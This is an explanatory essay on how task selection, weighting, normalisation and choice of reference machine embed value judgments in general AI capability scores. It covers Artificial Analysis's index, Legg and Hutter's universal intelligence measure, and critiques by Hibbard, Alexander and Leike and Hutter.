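# Value choices in the task mix of general AI capability tests

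## What does a general capability score add up?

A general capability test runs an artificial intelligence (AI) system on many different tasks and combines the results into one judgment of its overall ability, usually a number. For example, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude), publishes an "Intelligence Index" that combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* recommends the index for comparing models. Someone has to decide which tasks belong in such a test and how much each one counts. Some of those decisions can be settled with facts, but others depend on what people care about, and more testing will not settle them.

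A dangerous-capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers and regulators already use capability evaluations to judge whether a system is safe to deploy. A general score might therefore help them apply such a threshold, for instance as an early sign that a new system needs closer testing.

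### The parts of a score

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines machine intelligence mathematically and uses a coin game to introduce the parts of the definition. In each round, a player guesses how many of two tossed fifty-cent coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, which is whatever is being tested. The coins and the payout rule make up the environment, a process that receives the agent's actions (the guesses) and returns observations (how the coins landed) and rewards (a dollar or nothing). The agent's policy is its complete rule for choosing the next action from everything seen so far. "Always guess one" is a policy, and with fair coins it earns an average of fifty cents a round, compared with twenty-five for "always guess two". A cleverer policy would be to count the heads and change the guess if the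 coins looked biased.

The game has no separately stated goal because its payouts already fix one, so anyone who chooses an environment also chooses a goal. Suppose the game used the same coins but paid a dollar for every wrong guess. "Always guess two" would then earn seventy-five cents a round and "always guess one" would still earn fifty, so the worse player would become the better one without changing how it plays.

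Tests of language models have the same parts under plainer names. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. The AI system is the agent, a task such as repairing a faulty program corresponds to the environment, and the mark corresponds to the reward. A system may answer the same question differently each time, so its result on a task is normally its average mark over attempts.

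Write $\pi$ for the policy and $x_i(\pi)$ for its result on task $i$, converted to a scale that all the tasks share, such as 0 to 100. The score on $n$ tasks is then

$$S(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, x_i(\pi)$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight that multiplies the result of task $i$ before the addition. Weights are zero or positive, and test-makers usually choose weights that sum to one so that the score stays on the same scale as the results. The task mix consists of the tasks and their weights.

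*AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014), a survey of testing methods, gives essentially this formula, with each weight written as the probability of drawing that problem. Legg and Hutter's measure, universal intelligence, has the same form but covers infinitely many environments and gives simpler ones more weight. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), which studies the energy intelligence requires, goes directly from that infinite sum to a finite list of tasks, again multiplying performance on each task by its weight and adding the results.

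### A reversal with three tasks

Take two systems and three tasks: coding, translation, and care coordination, which means arranging a patient's appointments, referrals and home help across several providers.

| | Coding | Care coordination | Translation | Score, equal weights | Score, weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 72 |
| System B | 60 | 70 | 65 | 65 | 63 |

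With equal weights, B is the more capable system. With 60% of the weight on coding, A is more capable, scoring 54 + 8 + 10 = 72 to B's 36 + 14 + 13 = 63. Only the weights differ between the last two columns; the task results are the same. If the other two tasks split the remaining weight evenly, A moves ahead when coding's share passes three sevenths, or about 43%, so a buyer who raises that share from 40% to 45% should switch from preferring B to preferring A.

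The order reverses only because each system beats the other on at least one task. If A had scored higher on all three tasks, it would have won under any positive weights. The example therefore shows that weights can decide the order, but not how often they do.

Weights can matter a great deal in the indices of well-being that economists build from measures such as income, health and education. *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being* (Decancq and Lugo, 2010) recounts a 1987 study of the quality of life in 329 metropolitan areas of the United States. With the same data but different weights, 134 of the areas could rank first and 150 could rank last. Fifty-nine could rank either first or last. AI systems' results on different tasks may move together more closely than a city's climate, safety and economy do, which would make such reversals rarer.

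### Where the choices enter

Three decisions that come before the weighting can build a judgment about what matters into the score, just as the more obvious choice of weights does.

Someone first has to choose the tasks, and that choice can change which system wins. If translation is left out of the example, equal weights produce a tie at 65. If care coordination is left out instead, A wins 70 to 62.5. Decancq and Lugo point out that leaving a dimension out amounts to giving it a weight of zero, so a list of tasks already contains a judgment about everything missing from it. The Intelligence Index, for example, is mostly text and in English. Artificial Analysis tests speech and other languages separately, and a model's ability in them adds nothing to its index score. Adding a task can also change the result. With a second coding test on which the two systems again score 90 and 60, and all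 weights still equal, A wins 67.5 to 63.75. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for people who rank countries, warns about this kind of double counting, in which two indicators that measure the same thing give it their combined weight.

The score also depends on what counts as success. Suppose the test-maker ignores partial marks and counts a task as solved at 60 or above. A then solves one task out of three and B solves all of them. If the threshold is 75 instead, A still solves one but B solves none. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which proposes a formal measure based on how efficiently a system learns new skills, calls the level at which a task counts as solved a "subjective threshold". In its test of office automation, Artificial Analysis gives a system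 zero for a task if it breaks a guardrail (something that was in order at the start and had to stay so), however much of the work it finished. Whether that is too harsh depends on whether a broken guardrail is worse than an undone job.

For some tasks, people disagree about what a good answer looks like. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, ask where appropriate affirmation of a user ends and harmful flattery begins, and anyone grading conversations has to decide. Carro and colleagues separate the criterion, the quality an evaluator wants in an answer, from the metric, the formula that turns it into a number. Evaluators who confuse the two can no longer ask whether the metric suits the goal, and a precise metric can still measure something nobody wanted.

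It is easiest to add a weight by accident when putting scores on a common scale, a step that looks like bookkeeping. Hernández-Orallo gives the example of one problem marked from 0 to 1 and another marked from 0 to 10,000, where the second dominates any sum. In the three-task example, if someone reports coding out of 1,000 and forgets to convert it, the totals are 990 for A and 735 for B, and A wins under supposedly equal weights.

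Careful conversion removes the accident but still requires a decision. One of the tests in the Intelligence Index produces Elo ratings, which are based on head-to-head comparisons, as in chess, and have no natural zero or maximum. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and caps the result at 0 and 1. A lead of 200 Elo points therefore becomes a tenth of the scale, and since the test carries 15% of the index, the lead is worth 1.5 points out of 100. Dividing by 1,000 instead would make the same lead worth 3 points, as long as neither system hit the cap. The divisor therefore acts as a second weight, though nobody lists it as one. General-purpose methods also have side effects. The OECD observes that measuring each result by its distance from the average, in standard deviations, gives extreme results more influence, while ranking results discards the distances between them.

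Finally, test-makers can set weights explicitly. Artificial Analysis gives 25% of its index to each of four areas (knowledge work, coding, science and general ability) and divides each quarter unequally among the tests inside it. One test of scientific computing work has 70 tasks and makes up 15% of the index, while a test of 1,000 difficult questions makes up 10%. A single task in the first test moves the index about 21 times as much as a single question in the second. That may be right, since the tasks are probably much longer, but it is a judgment. Chollet's measure calls this weight "task value" and defines it as how important skill at each task is to whoever defines the test. Someone measuring human-like intelligence would give no value to tasks that are irrelevant to human experience.

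Adding up the results is also a choice. A sum lets a high result on one task offset a low one on another, as A's coding does for its poor care coordination. Hernández-Orallo also lists worst-case scoring, where a system's score is its lowest result. By that rule B wins, 60 to 40, no matter how much anyone values coding.

### Values, errors and forecasts

People who disagree about a score may be disagreeing about different things. Suppose the marker misread some of B's programs and B's coding result should have been 68. This is a measurement error that more attempts or better marking would reveal, and everyone who uses the score has a reason to want it fixed, whatever they care about.

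A claim about where the system will be used is a forecast. If a hospital expects 60% of its requests to involve code, it can eventually check that figure against its records. Some scores rest on such forecasts. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes indexes for single fields, such as law or finance, that weight each capability by how often it appears in the field's real-world tasks.

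A value choice is a decision that rests on a judgment about which goals or outcomes matter, and that data alone cannot settle. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) briefly distinguishes it from a forecast by noting that a test's mix of cases may reflect either how often they naturally occur or a deliberate effort to concentrate on the important ones.

In practice, turning a forecast into weights requires a value choice. Suppose the hospital correctly forecasts that 60% of requests will be for programming, 20% for care coordination and 20% for translation. Using those shares as weights assumes that a success is worth the same in every task. If the hospital holds that a success in care coordination matters ten times as much as one in programming or translation, the weights become roughly 0.21, 0.71 and 0.07, and B wins by 67.5 to 51.4. Research could show how many patients suffer when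 a referral goes missing, but not how to weigh that harm against hours of a programmer's time.

Burden also argues that people test a system to predict how it will perform once in use. When that use is already fixed, as it is for a system that will only ever translate, choosing weights can be treated as a technical job of finding the ones that predict best. A test of general capability has no single use behind it, so someone must first decide which later performances the score should predict, and how to trade them against each other when they diverge. Decancq and Lugo trace the underlying point to the philosopher David Hume, who held that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

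A value choice is still not arbitrary, because people can argue about the reasons for it. The hospital can give reasons for its factor of ten, and someone else can show that those reasons are bad.

### Why equal weights look like no weights

Most test-makers don't state any weights and simply take the average. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, describe uniform averaging as the usual way to summarise a benchmark and say it means "implicitly treating every test item as equally valuable".

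Calling a score an average helps to hide the choice of weights behind it. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) scores language models on areas of banking and finance with a formula that includes a weight for each work activity. It sets every weight to 1 by default and calls the result a "simple unweighted average". But the scores it averages already carry weights from an earlier step. Those weights change over time, because benchmarks that distinguish between current models gain weight and benchmarks that nearly every model has mastered lose it.

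*From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) proposes unequal weights for ten abilities in a test of artificial general intelligence, from 14% for reasoning down to 6% for processing speed, and says that other research teams might defend different figures. It calls the equal-weight score "the null model", a statistician's term for a baseline that assumes no effect. But giving each ability 10% is just as definite a claim, because it implies that processing speed matters exactly as much as reasoning. The paper sensibly recommends publishing both scores and concluding that equal weighting did no harm if they track each other closely.

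The OECD handbook says that "equal weighting does not mean 'no weights'". It adds that whether weights are equal depends on what one counts. If ten tests have equal weights and eight of them are on coding, coding makes up 80% of the score. Fixing a share for each category, as Artificial Analysis does, prevents that, but somebody then has to define the categories, and splitting one in two would change every share.

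Equal weights can be defended when there is no reliable basis for choosing others. Decancq and Lugo quote two researchers who wanted to weight ten kinds of hardship by their importance to legislators and the public, found no reliable way to do so, and counted them equally. Their choice was understandable, but it wasn't neutral. Any set of weights determines how large a gain on one task makup for a loss on another. In the three-task example, equal weights mean that a system that loses ten points in care coordination and gains ten in coding is rated exactly as capable as before.

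## Can simplicity decide how much each environment counts?

Equal weights are also a choice, so a test-maker might hope to find weights that nobody has to choose. Legg and Hutter looked for them in the theory of computation. *Universal Intelligence* notes that culture, values and theory all influence the task mix of an ordinary intelligence test. It proposes including every environment that a computer could simulate and weighting each by its simplicity.

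### How the measure works

The agent and the environment take turns, which produces a history $o_1 r_1 a_1 o_2 r_2 a_2 \ldots$ of observations, rewards and actions. After any such history, the policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each next action, and the environment $\mu$ gives the probability of each next observation and reward. The agent may not understand language, so it has to learn its goal from the rewards, much as a dog does from treats.

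A policy's value in an environment is the total reward it can expect to earn there:

$$V_\mu^\pi = \mathbf{E}\,[\,r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + \cdots\,]$$

$\mathbf{E}$ denotes the average over all random outcomes. The value is at most 1 because Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.

They also include only environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate. A fair coin qualifies because a program can calculate that heads has a probability of one half, even though it can't predict the tosses. Without this restriction, the measure would include environments that no computer could run as a test, and most of these would have no structure for an agent to learn.

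The next step is to assign each environment a number for how simple it is. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols, written $K$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a typical random string has no description much shorter than itself. Program lengths depend on the programming language, so the definition fixes one by choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Legg and Hutter then put all the admissible environments in a numbered list and define the complexity $K(\mu)$ of an environment $\mu$ as the length of the shortest program that prints its number.

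Each environment gets the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so every additional bit halves it.

| Complexity $K$ | Weight | Multiple of a 20-bit environment's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 32,768 |
| 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1,024 |
| 20 bits | 1/1,048,576 | 1 |

Multiplying each value by its weight and adding the results gives the policy's universal intelligence:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

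Here $E$ is the set of all admissible environments. No program for the reference machine is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1 and the score lies between 0 and 1. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no algorithm can find $K$ for every environment. Legg and Hutter offer it as a definition that practical tests could approximate, for example by trying an agent on a large sample of environments.

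Simple environments count far more than complex ones. Raising a policy's value by 0.1 in a single 5-bit environment adds as much to its score as going from no reward to full reward in about 3,277 environments of 20 bits. Legg and Hutter conclude that a specialist such as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing else. They rank it below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which action has given the most reward after each observation and acts at random a tenth of the time.

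### Why simple environments get more weight

Legg and Hutter's first reason for unequal weights is that there are infinitely many environments. If each had the same positive weight, however small, the weights would add up to infinity, and if each had a weight of zero, every agent would score zero. The weights therefore have to shrink towards zero, but the simplest environments don't have to get the most weight. A test-maker could give the most weight to environments of around 1,000 bits and less to simpler and more complex ones, and still keep the total finite.

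Legg and Hutter put simplicity first because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Almost everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces those four numbers, but its next one is 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they already reward people for using Occam's razor, and Legg and Hutter want their measure to do the same.

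Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game. A questioner lays out twenty ten-dollar notes, points to the first and asks "Yes or no?" Anyone who says yes gets the note. After twelve rounds the sensible answer is clearly yes, but in this game whoever says yes in round thirteen is shot. Legg and Hutter still regard yes as the intelligent answer, given what the player knows, and want the measure to reward it on average. The weights can do this if the program for the deadly game is longer than the program for a harmless one. If it is ten bits longer, the harmless game has 1,024 times the weight, and a policy of saying yes scores better on average.

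In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) reject using Occam's razor to weight environments. They welcome the idea of judging decisions across many environments, but know of no serious basis for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They also find simplicity too vague, and point out that simple and complex things coexist at every scale, such as particles and galaxies, or individual people and nations.

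Kolmogorov complexity at least makes simplicity precise, once someone has picked a reference machine. There is also an argument for the weights. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) suppose that some unknown computer program generates the problem an agent faces. If we know nothing about that program, we might treat it as the result of coin flips. Five flips produce a given 5-bit program one time in 32, and twenty flips produce a given 20-bit program about one time in a million. These probabilities are the weights in the table. However, this argument replaces the assumption that all environments are equally likely with the assumption that all coin-flip sequences are, and nobody has shown that the tasks AI systems face arise in anything like that way.

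How much this matters depends on what the weights are for. If $2^{-K}$ is meant to forecast which environments agents will meet, it needs evidence, and Dominitz and Manski are right to ask for it. Legg and Hutter could instead say that they want the weights to reward a good habit of reasoning. They would then need no evidence about which environments are common, but they would be making a judgment about what an intelligence test should reward.

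### Other judgments in the definition

The limit on total reward, which looks like a technical convenience, gives every goal the same maximum value. Winning at tic-tac-toe and curing a disease can each be worth at most 1. Environments are then weighted only by simplicity, regardless of how important their goals are. A simulation of tic-tac-toe needs a far shorter program than a simulation of a disease, so tic-tac-toe counts for much more.

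Rewards also can't fall below zero, so a policy that causes a disaster scores no worse than one that does nothing useful. In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Alexander (2019) compares an agent with a copy of it that stops playing once it has earned a total of 1. The copy can never finish ahead if rewards can't be negative, but if they can, it may avoid heavy losses later on while giving up further gains. Alexander concludes that which of the two is more intelligent should depend on how much risk we are willing to take.

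The definition also has to compare early rewards with late ones, because which agent is better can depend on how long we are prepared to wait. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. Another spends 80 rounds exploring, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first has 90 and the second has 36. The second catches up at round 640 and stays ahead after that.

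Researchers usually keep total reward finite by discounting, so that a reward counts for less the later it comes. Legg and Hutter avoided this because somebody has to choose the discount rate, and any fixed rate makes the agent short-sighted. If each reward counts for 5% less than it would have one step earlier, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead. They instead limit the total reward each environment can give, which keeps the sum finite without discounting. Rewards can then follow a different timetable in each environment. Some of their examples give up to $2^{-k}$ at step $k$, so half of the possible reward comes at the first step and 97% within the first five. Another environment could give nothing until step 1,000.

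The preference between early and late rewards remains, though. It now depends on how much weight the hasty and patient environments get, which in turn depends on the lengths of their programs. Alexander thinks time discounting is full of arbitrary decisions with no known connection to intelligence, and that a definition should leave such decisions open as parameters instead of hiding them.

Finally, weighting environments by simplicity counts harmful goals about as much as helpful ones. Any environment that gives a single reward between 0 and 1 at the end can be reversed to give 1 minus that reward. If the original rewards an agent for protecting a simulated town, the agent scores highest in the reversed version by letting the town come to harm. The reversed version needs only one more short instruction, so the two environments have similar weights. This makes sense in a measure of ability,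 since doing harm can also take skill. But anyone who wants to know whether a system will be useful is unlikely to count the two goals equally.

The measure in *Universal Intelligence* needs no human judge to give an opinion, as the Turing test does, but it still depends on human choices. *Universal Intelligence* states that the measure "does not depend on any subjective criteria", by which Legg and Hutter mainly mean that it needs no such judge. In the same list of the measure's virtues, they caution that "the relative intelligence of agents can change if we change our reference machine". They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine is simple, and admit that nobody has found an elegant way to choose one. Later proofs confirm that the choice can change rankings. Even with the machine fixed, people chose to give every environment the same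 maximum reward, to exclude punishments, and to halve an environment's weight with each extra bit in its description.

### What equal weights would measure

If all these weights are open to dispute, equal weights may seem preferable. Legg and Hutter can't use them because their set of environments is infinite, but they are possible for a finite list. In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2008) worked out what equal weights would measure in the finite case.

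Hibbard's environments are finite state machines. Each has a limited number of internal states and a table that gives the next state, the observation and the reward for every combination of state and action. He includes all machines within a range of sizes, weights machines of the same size equally, and requires that a machine never return to a state it has left. He then proves that every agent gets the same score, which is the average of the possible rewards.

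Suppose a game lasts one step, the agent can go left or right, and the reward is 0 or 1. There are four possible games: both directions are rewarded, neither is, only left is, or only right is. Each direction is rewarded in two of the four, so every policy averages 0.5 if the games count equally. In longer games, the agent reaches a new state at each step. For every game that gives 1 for the action it takes there, another gives 0 and is otherwise identical. The two games behave the same way up to that moment, so the agent can't tell from what it has seen which one it faces. An intelligent agent therefore gets the same average score as one that acts at random.

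The condition that a machine never returns to an old state is essential, because otherwise the agent could remember that going left earned a reward in a state and go left again when it came back. Hibbard defends the condition as realistic, because the second law of thermodynamics prevents the universe from repeating itself exactly. But people don't need exact repetition. As he says, they predict by noticing that a situation resembles earlier ones, and in his equally weighted collection such a resemblance doesn't help predict what comes next.

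Hibbard's result is related to the No Free Lunch theorem. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved that when an algorithm that searches for the best solution performs better on one class of problems, its performance on another class offsets the gain. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a search for the highest point of an unknown landscape. If all landscapes are equally likely, a method that always climbs finds the summit no faster than one that always goes downhill. The theorem assumes that a search never tests the same point twice, and Hibbard's ban on repeated states serves the same purpose in his model.

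Everitt and colleagues also give the exact condition for such a tie. The heights in a landscape can be rearranged among its points in different ways. If, for every set of heights, a scheme makes all the arrangements equally likely, then all methods perform equally on every measure of performance. If any two arrangements of the same heights differ in probability, some method has an advantage on some measure.

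Some critics of *Universal Intelligence* argued that the no-free-lunch theorem makes a universal measure impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that the theorem doesn't apply because their measure gives environments unequal weights. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), which Hutter co-wrote, calls the theorem's assumption of equal likelihood absurd for any real situation. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) makes a similar case about learning from examples. If every way of labelling things "yes" or "no" is equally likely, any algorithm can expect to get half of the unseen cases wrong, whatever examples it has studied. The paper proposes giving simple hypotheses more weight.

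These replies are convincing up to a point. The world obviously has patterns, and a test that ignored them would be useless. But the replies also imply that a general measure can tell agents apart only if it favours some environments over others, either through their weights or through the choice of which to include. Favouring simple environments is one way to do that, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer it to any other way that leaves the agent something to learn.

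Everitt and colleagues prove that weighting by simplicity also gives some search methods only a limited advantage over others, because some simple problems are hard. Suppose exactly one of about a million boxes contains a prize. Twenty bits are enough to identify the box, so the problem has a short description. Without those bits, any method needs about half a million tries on average. Problems of this kind carry enough weight that the expected length of a search still grows in proportion to the number of boxes, although the researchers add that the proportion may be so small that it hardly matters in practice.

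### Questions and answers

Hibbard also challenged the use of Occam's razor to justify the weights. When a scientist looks for a program that explains some data, the program is an answer, and it makes sense to prefer a short one. In Legg and Hutter's measure, the programs are the environments that an agent has to cope with, so they are questions. He argued that longer programs are harder questions, so perhaps they should get more weight. He kept this point in the shorter version that he published in 2009, although the reviewers had discouraged it.

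He saw two difficulties with it himself. With infinitely many environments, the weights have to approach zero as the programs get longer, whatever the test-maker would like. A test-maker may also want to weight environments by how often they occur, and short programs would then get more weight if programs arise from something like random coin flips.

Legg and Hutter could add that an agent that uses Occam's razor does well only where the simple hypothesis is usually true, so a test that rewards using it has to contain plenty of simple environments. Giving too much weight to complex environments would bring back the No Free Lunch problem, at least for finite problems like the landscapes, because most of the landscapes with the longest descriptions are close to random and a clever method gains little on them.

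But this doesn't justify halving the weight with every extra bit of program length. Hibbard's finite model can give larger machines more weight than smaller ones. He eventually suggests writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic, and setting a minimum as well as a maximum length for the programs. That would give more weight to environments that resemble the physical world and keep a few very short programs from deciding the result.

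Other researchers share that last worry. Alexander says that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits almost completely determine an agent's score. The size of the individual weights is not enough to prove this, because each extra bit halves an environment's weight but also makes room for roughly twice as many environments. The share of the total that lies beyond 100 bits therefore depends on the reference machine. Hibbard makes a safer claim, that however small a margin one picks, a finite number of environments determines all of the score except that margin. He adds that an agent could get lucky with its first few moves in some simple, heavily weighted environments and gain a lead that a better agent could never make up in difficult ones.

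Legg and Hutter partly answer this by distinguishing complexity from difficulty. An environment is complex if its shortest program is long, and difficult if even its simplest good solution is complex. They describe an intricate world that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Its program is very long, but an agent that does nothing performs perfectly. Hibbard was therefore wrong to assume that longer programs always produce harder problems. The million boxes show that a short program can also produce a problem that takes a very long time to solve, so a measure that favours simple environments doesn't necessarily favour easy ones.

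Legg and Hutter's measure does give the most weight to the very simplest environments, however, and the distinction doesn't show that they deserve so much. Legg and Hutter weight by complexity because they apply Occam's razor to an agent's picture of its whole environment, including parts unrelated to reward. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) uses much the same distinction but reaches the opposite conclusion. In his view, simple and uninteresting environments dominate Legg and Hutter's measure, and a test should look for the shortest description of an acceptable policy rather than of the environment.

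His own test asks language models to continue sequences that follow a hidden pattern. He estimates each sequence's difficulty from the shortest hint he can find that leads a small language model to the right continuation, with an allowance for how long the model has to work on it. The twelve models tested did worse on sequences with higher estimates, with a rank correlation of −0.79. Researchers can therefore estimate the difficulty of a solution in practice, at least for puzzles like these. The estimates still depend on a reference machine, here a language model trained on human writing. A pattern such as the kings and queens of England counts as simple because people have written about it so often.

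## How far does the reference machine decide who counts as intelligent?

Later proofs show that for almost any agent, some reference machine ranks it at or near the top. Legg and Hutter had expected the choice of machine to matter little for highly intelligent agents. A basic theorem gave them some reason to, because it limits how much measures of complexity can differ between two machines, but that limit is far too loose to keep rankings stable.

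### What the invariance theorem guarantees

A universal machine can run another machine's programs once it has read a compiler, which is a program that translates between their languages. Suppose a program on machine $V$ prints a string $s$. If we put a compiler for $V$ in front of it, machine $U$ will print $s$ too. The shortest program for $s$ on $U$ is therefore longer than the shortest one on $V$ by at most the length of the compiler, $c$:

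$$K_U(s) \le K_V(s) + c$$

This is the invariance theorem, which Müller (2010) proves briefly in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. The constant $c$ is the same for every string. A compiler for $U$ that runs on $V$ gives a similar bound in the other direction.

This guarantee is strong for long strings. If the shortest program on $V$ has a million bits and the compiler has 300, then $U$ needs at most 1,000,300 bits, a difference of 0.03%. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a similar guarantee for an ideal predictor that prefers simple hypotheses. The predictor makes a limited number of mistakes on any computable sequence of bits. That limit is proportional to the sequence's complexity, so changing the machine moves it by only a constant.

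In universal intelligence, however, an environment's weight falls exponentially with its complexity, so 300 extra bits divide the weight by $2^{300}$, a number with 91 digits. Changing the reference machine can therefore change the order of the agents, because the theorem sets only a maximum on the extra bits, and one environment may need all 300 while another needs none. If every environment became 300 bits longer, all the weights would be divided by the same number and the order would stay the same.

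Suppose agents A and B perform differently only in a maze and a card game. On one machine, each environment takes two bits to describe, so each has a weight of 1/4. On other machines, the maze takes more bits to describe, while the card game still takes two.

| | Value in maze | Value in card game | Score, maze at 2 bits | Score, maze at 3 bits | Score, maze at 5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.250 | 0.150 | 0.075 |
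| Agent B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.225 | 0.200 | 0.181 |

One extra bit is enough to put B ahead of A. With three extra bits, the maze has a weight of 1/32 and B has more than twice A's score.

The theorem does imply a weak guarantee about rankings. A's total is the sum of its advantages over B in the environments where A does better, each multiplied by the environment's weight. B's total is defined the same way, and the agent with the larger total ranks higher. If the two compilers have lengths $c$ and $c'$, changing the machine can shift the ratio of these totals by a factor of at most $2^{c+c'}$, so A is guaranteed to stay ahead if its total is more than $2^{c+c'}$ times B's. In the table, A's total is only 1.2 times B's. Even if both compilers were just 10 bits long, A's total would have to be about a million times B's for the theorem to guarantee its rank.

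Müller gives an example in which two universal machines assign very different weights to the same string. The string records the results of a million coin tosses as bits. On a sensible machine there is almost certainly no short program for it, so its weight is about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. A second machine prints the string when its input is 0, and runs any program on the sensible machine when the input is 1 followed by that program. On this machine the string has a weight of at least one half. Müller points out that algorithmic information theory offers no obvious way to decide which machine is the better choice.

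### A machine built around one environment

Hibbard used the same trick on environments, proving that for any environment and any $\varepsilon > 0$, some reference machine gives that environment a weight of 1/2 and all the others a combined weight of less than $\varepsilon$.

Take chess as the chosen environment and 0.01 as the margin. Hibbard's construction needs a whole number $n$ for which $2^{-n}$ is below the margin, and 7 is the smallest, since 1/128 is about 0.008. The new machine then works as follows:

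- The one-bit program "1" runs the chess environment, which therefore has a weight of 1/2.
- Programs that start with between one and seven zeros and then a 1 never finish, so they add nothing.
- After eight zeros, the machine runs whatever follows exactly as an ordinary machine would.

Every environment other than chess now needs eight more bits than on the ordinary machine, so its weight is 1/256 of what it was. The ordinary weights added up to at most 1, so the total weight of these environments is now at most 1/256, or about 0.004.

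If Deep Blue earns 0.9 in the chess environment and nothing anywhere else, it scores 0.45 on Hibbard's machine, far above the very low score Legg and Hutter expected. A broad learner that earns 0.3 at chess and full marks in every other environment scores at most 0.154. The machine can still run every program, and the formula for intelligence hasn't changed.

Hibbard concluded that a useful measure needs some constraint on the reference machine. In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) suggest instead that the measure's dependence on the machine could be a feature, since there are many kinds of intelligence. Someone who wants to measure chess intelligence, they suggest, could deliberately choose a machine on which chess environments are easy to program. That is reasonable, but it means giving up the idea that the mathematics determines the task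 mix.

Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, prove that for a large class of weighted measures, including Legg and Hutter's up to a constant factor, there is a single environment in which each agent's expected reward equals its measured intelligence. This environment acts as if it had drawn one of the ordinary environments at the start, with the weights as the odds, and then kept to it. The reference machine sets those weights, so choosing one is equivalent to choosing the odds of the draw.

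Drawing the environment at random matters because, as Alexander had shown earlier, no single deterministic environment can measure intelligence well. For every agent, there is another that ignores everything it sees, replays the same actions from memory, and earns the same reward. A fixed list of actions is much less useful when the agent doesn't know which environment has been drawn. But on Hibbard's machine, if the chosen environment is deterministic, the agent that replays a list scores within $\varepsilon$ of the agent it copies.

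### How the ideal agent can come last

Specialists score too high on Hibbard's reference machine. Leike and Hutter showed that a bad choice of machine can also make the theory's ideal agent behave very badly, and they called their results "entirely negative".

Hutter defined the agent AIXI some years before the intelligence measure. AIXI uses the reference machine's weights as its initial probabilities for which environment it is in. It then gives more weight to environments that predicted its observations, and at each step it takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run it exactly. An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward under the same weights, so AIXI has the highest possible score if it and the measure use the same machine, as Hibbard notes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Leike and Hutter studied what happens when the machines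 differ, or when someone picks the shared machine badly. Their version of the measure discounts future rewards and admits a slightly larger set of environments than the original.

Leike and Hutter begin with a machine on which all agents tie. Suppose rewards count for only 20 steps and the agent has two buttons. Every program on this machine begins with 20 bits that specify, for each step, whether the environment swaps the buttons. The roughly one million swapping patterns have equal weight, so at every step a press of the left button is equally likely to register as left or right, and no policy can do better than any other. Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because it has no programs of 20 bits or fewer, and the tie disappears if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same.

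Leike and Hutter's main construction, the "dogmatic prior", is harder to dismiss. It starts with any policy that a computer can run, such as "always do nothing", and adds a world that looks exactly like the ordinary mixture of environments while the agent follows that policy. If the agent ever departs from the policy, this world gives zero reward forever, an outcome they call hell. They give this world a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of $\varepsilon/2$.

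With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, AIXI initially assigns about 99% probability to disobedience leading to hell. Its expected reward for disobeying is then at most about 0.0099, even if the ordinary world would give it the maximum reward. As long as the expected reward for doing nothing is above 0.01, AIXI does nothing. It never corrects its belief, because only disobeying would reveal which world it is in.

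This makes AIXI copy almost any behaviour. In Leike and Hutter's example, AIXI predicts a sequence of bits and gets a reward for each correct prediction. If the dogma is a policy that gets every third bit right, AIXI also gets only a third right, which is worse than random guessing. Three results about intelligence scores follow.

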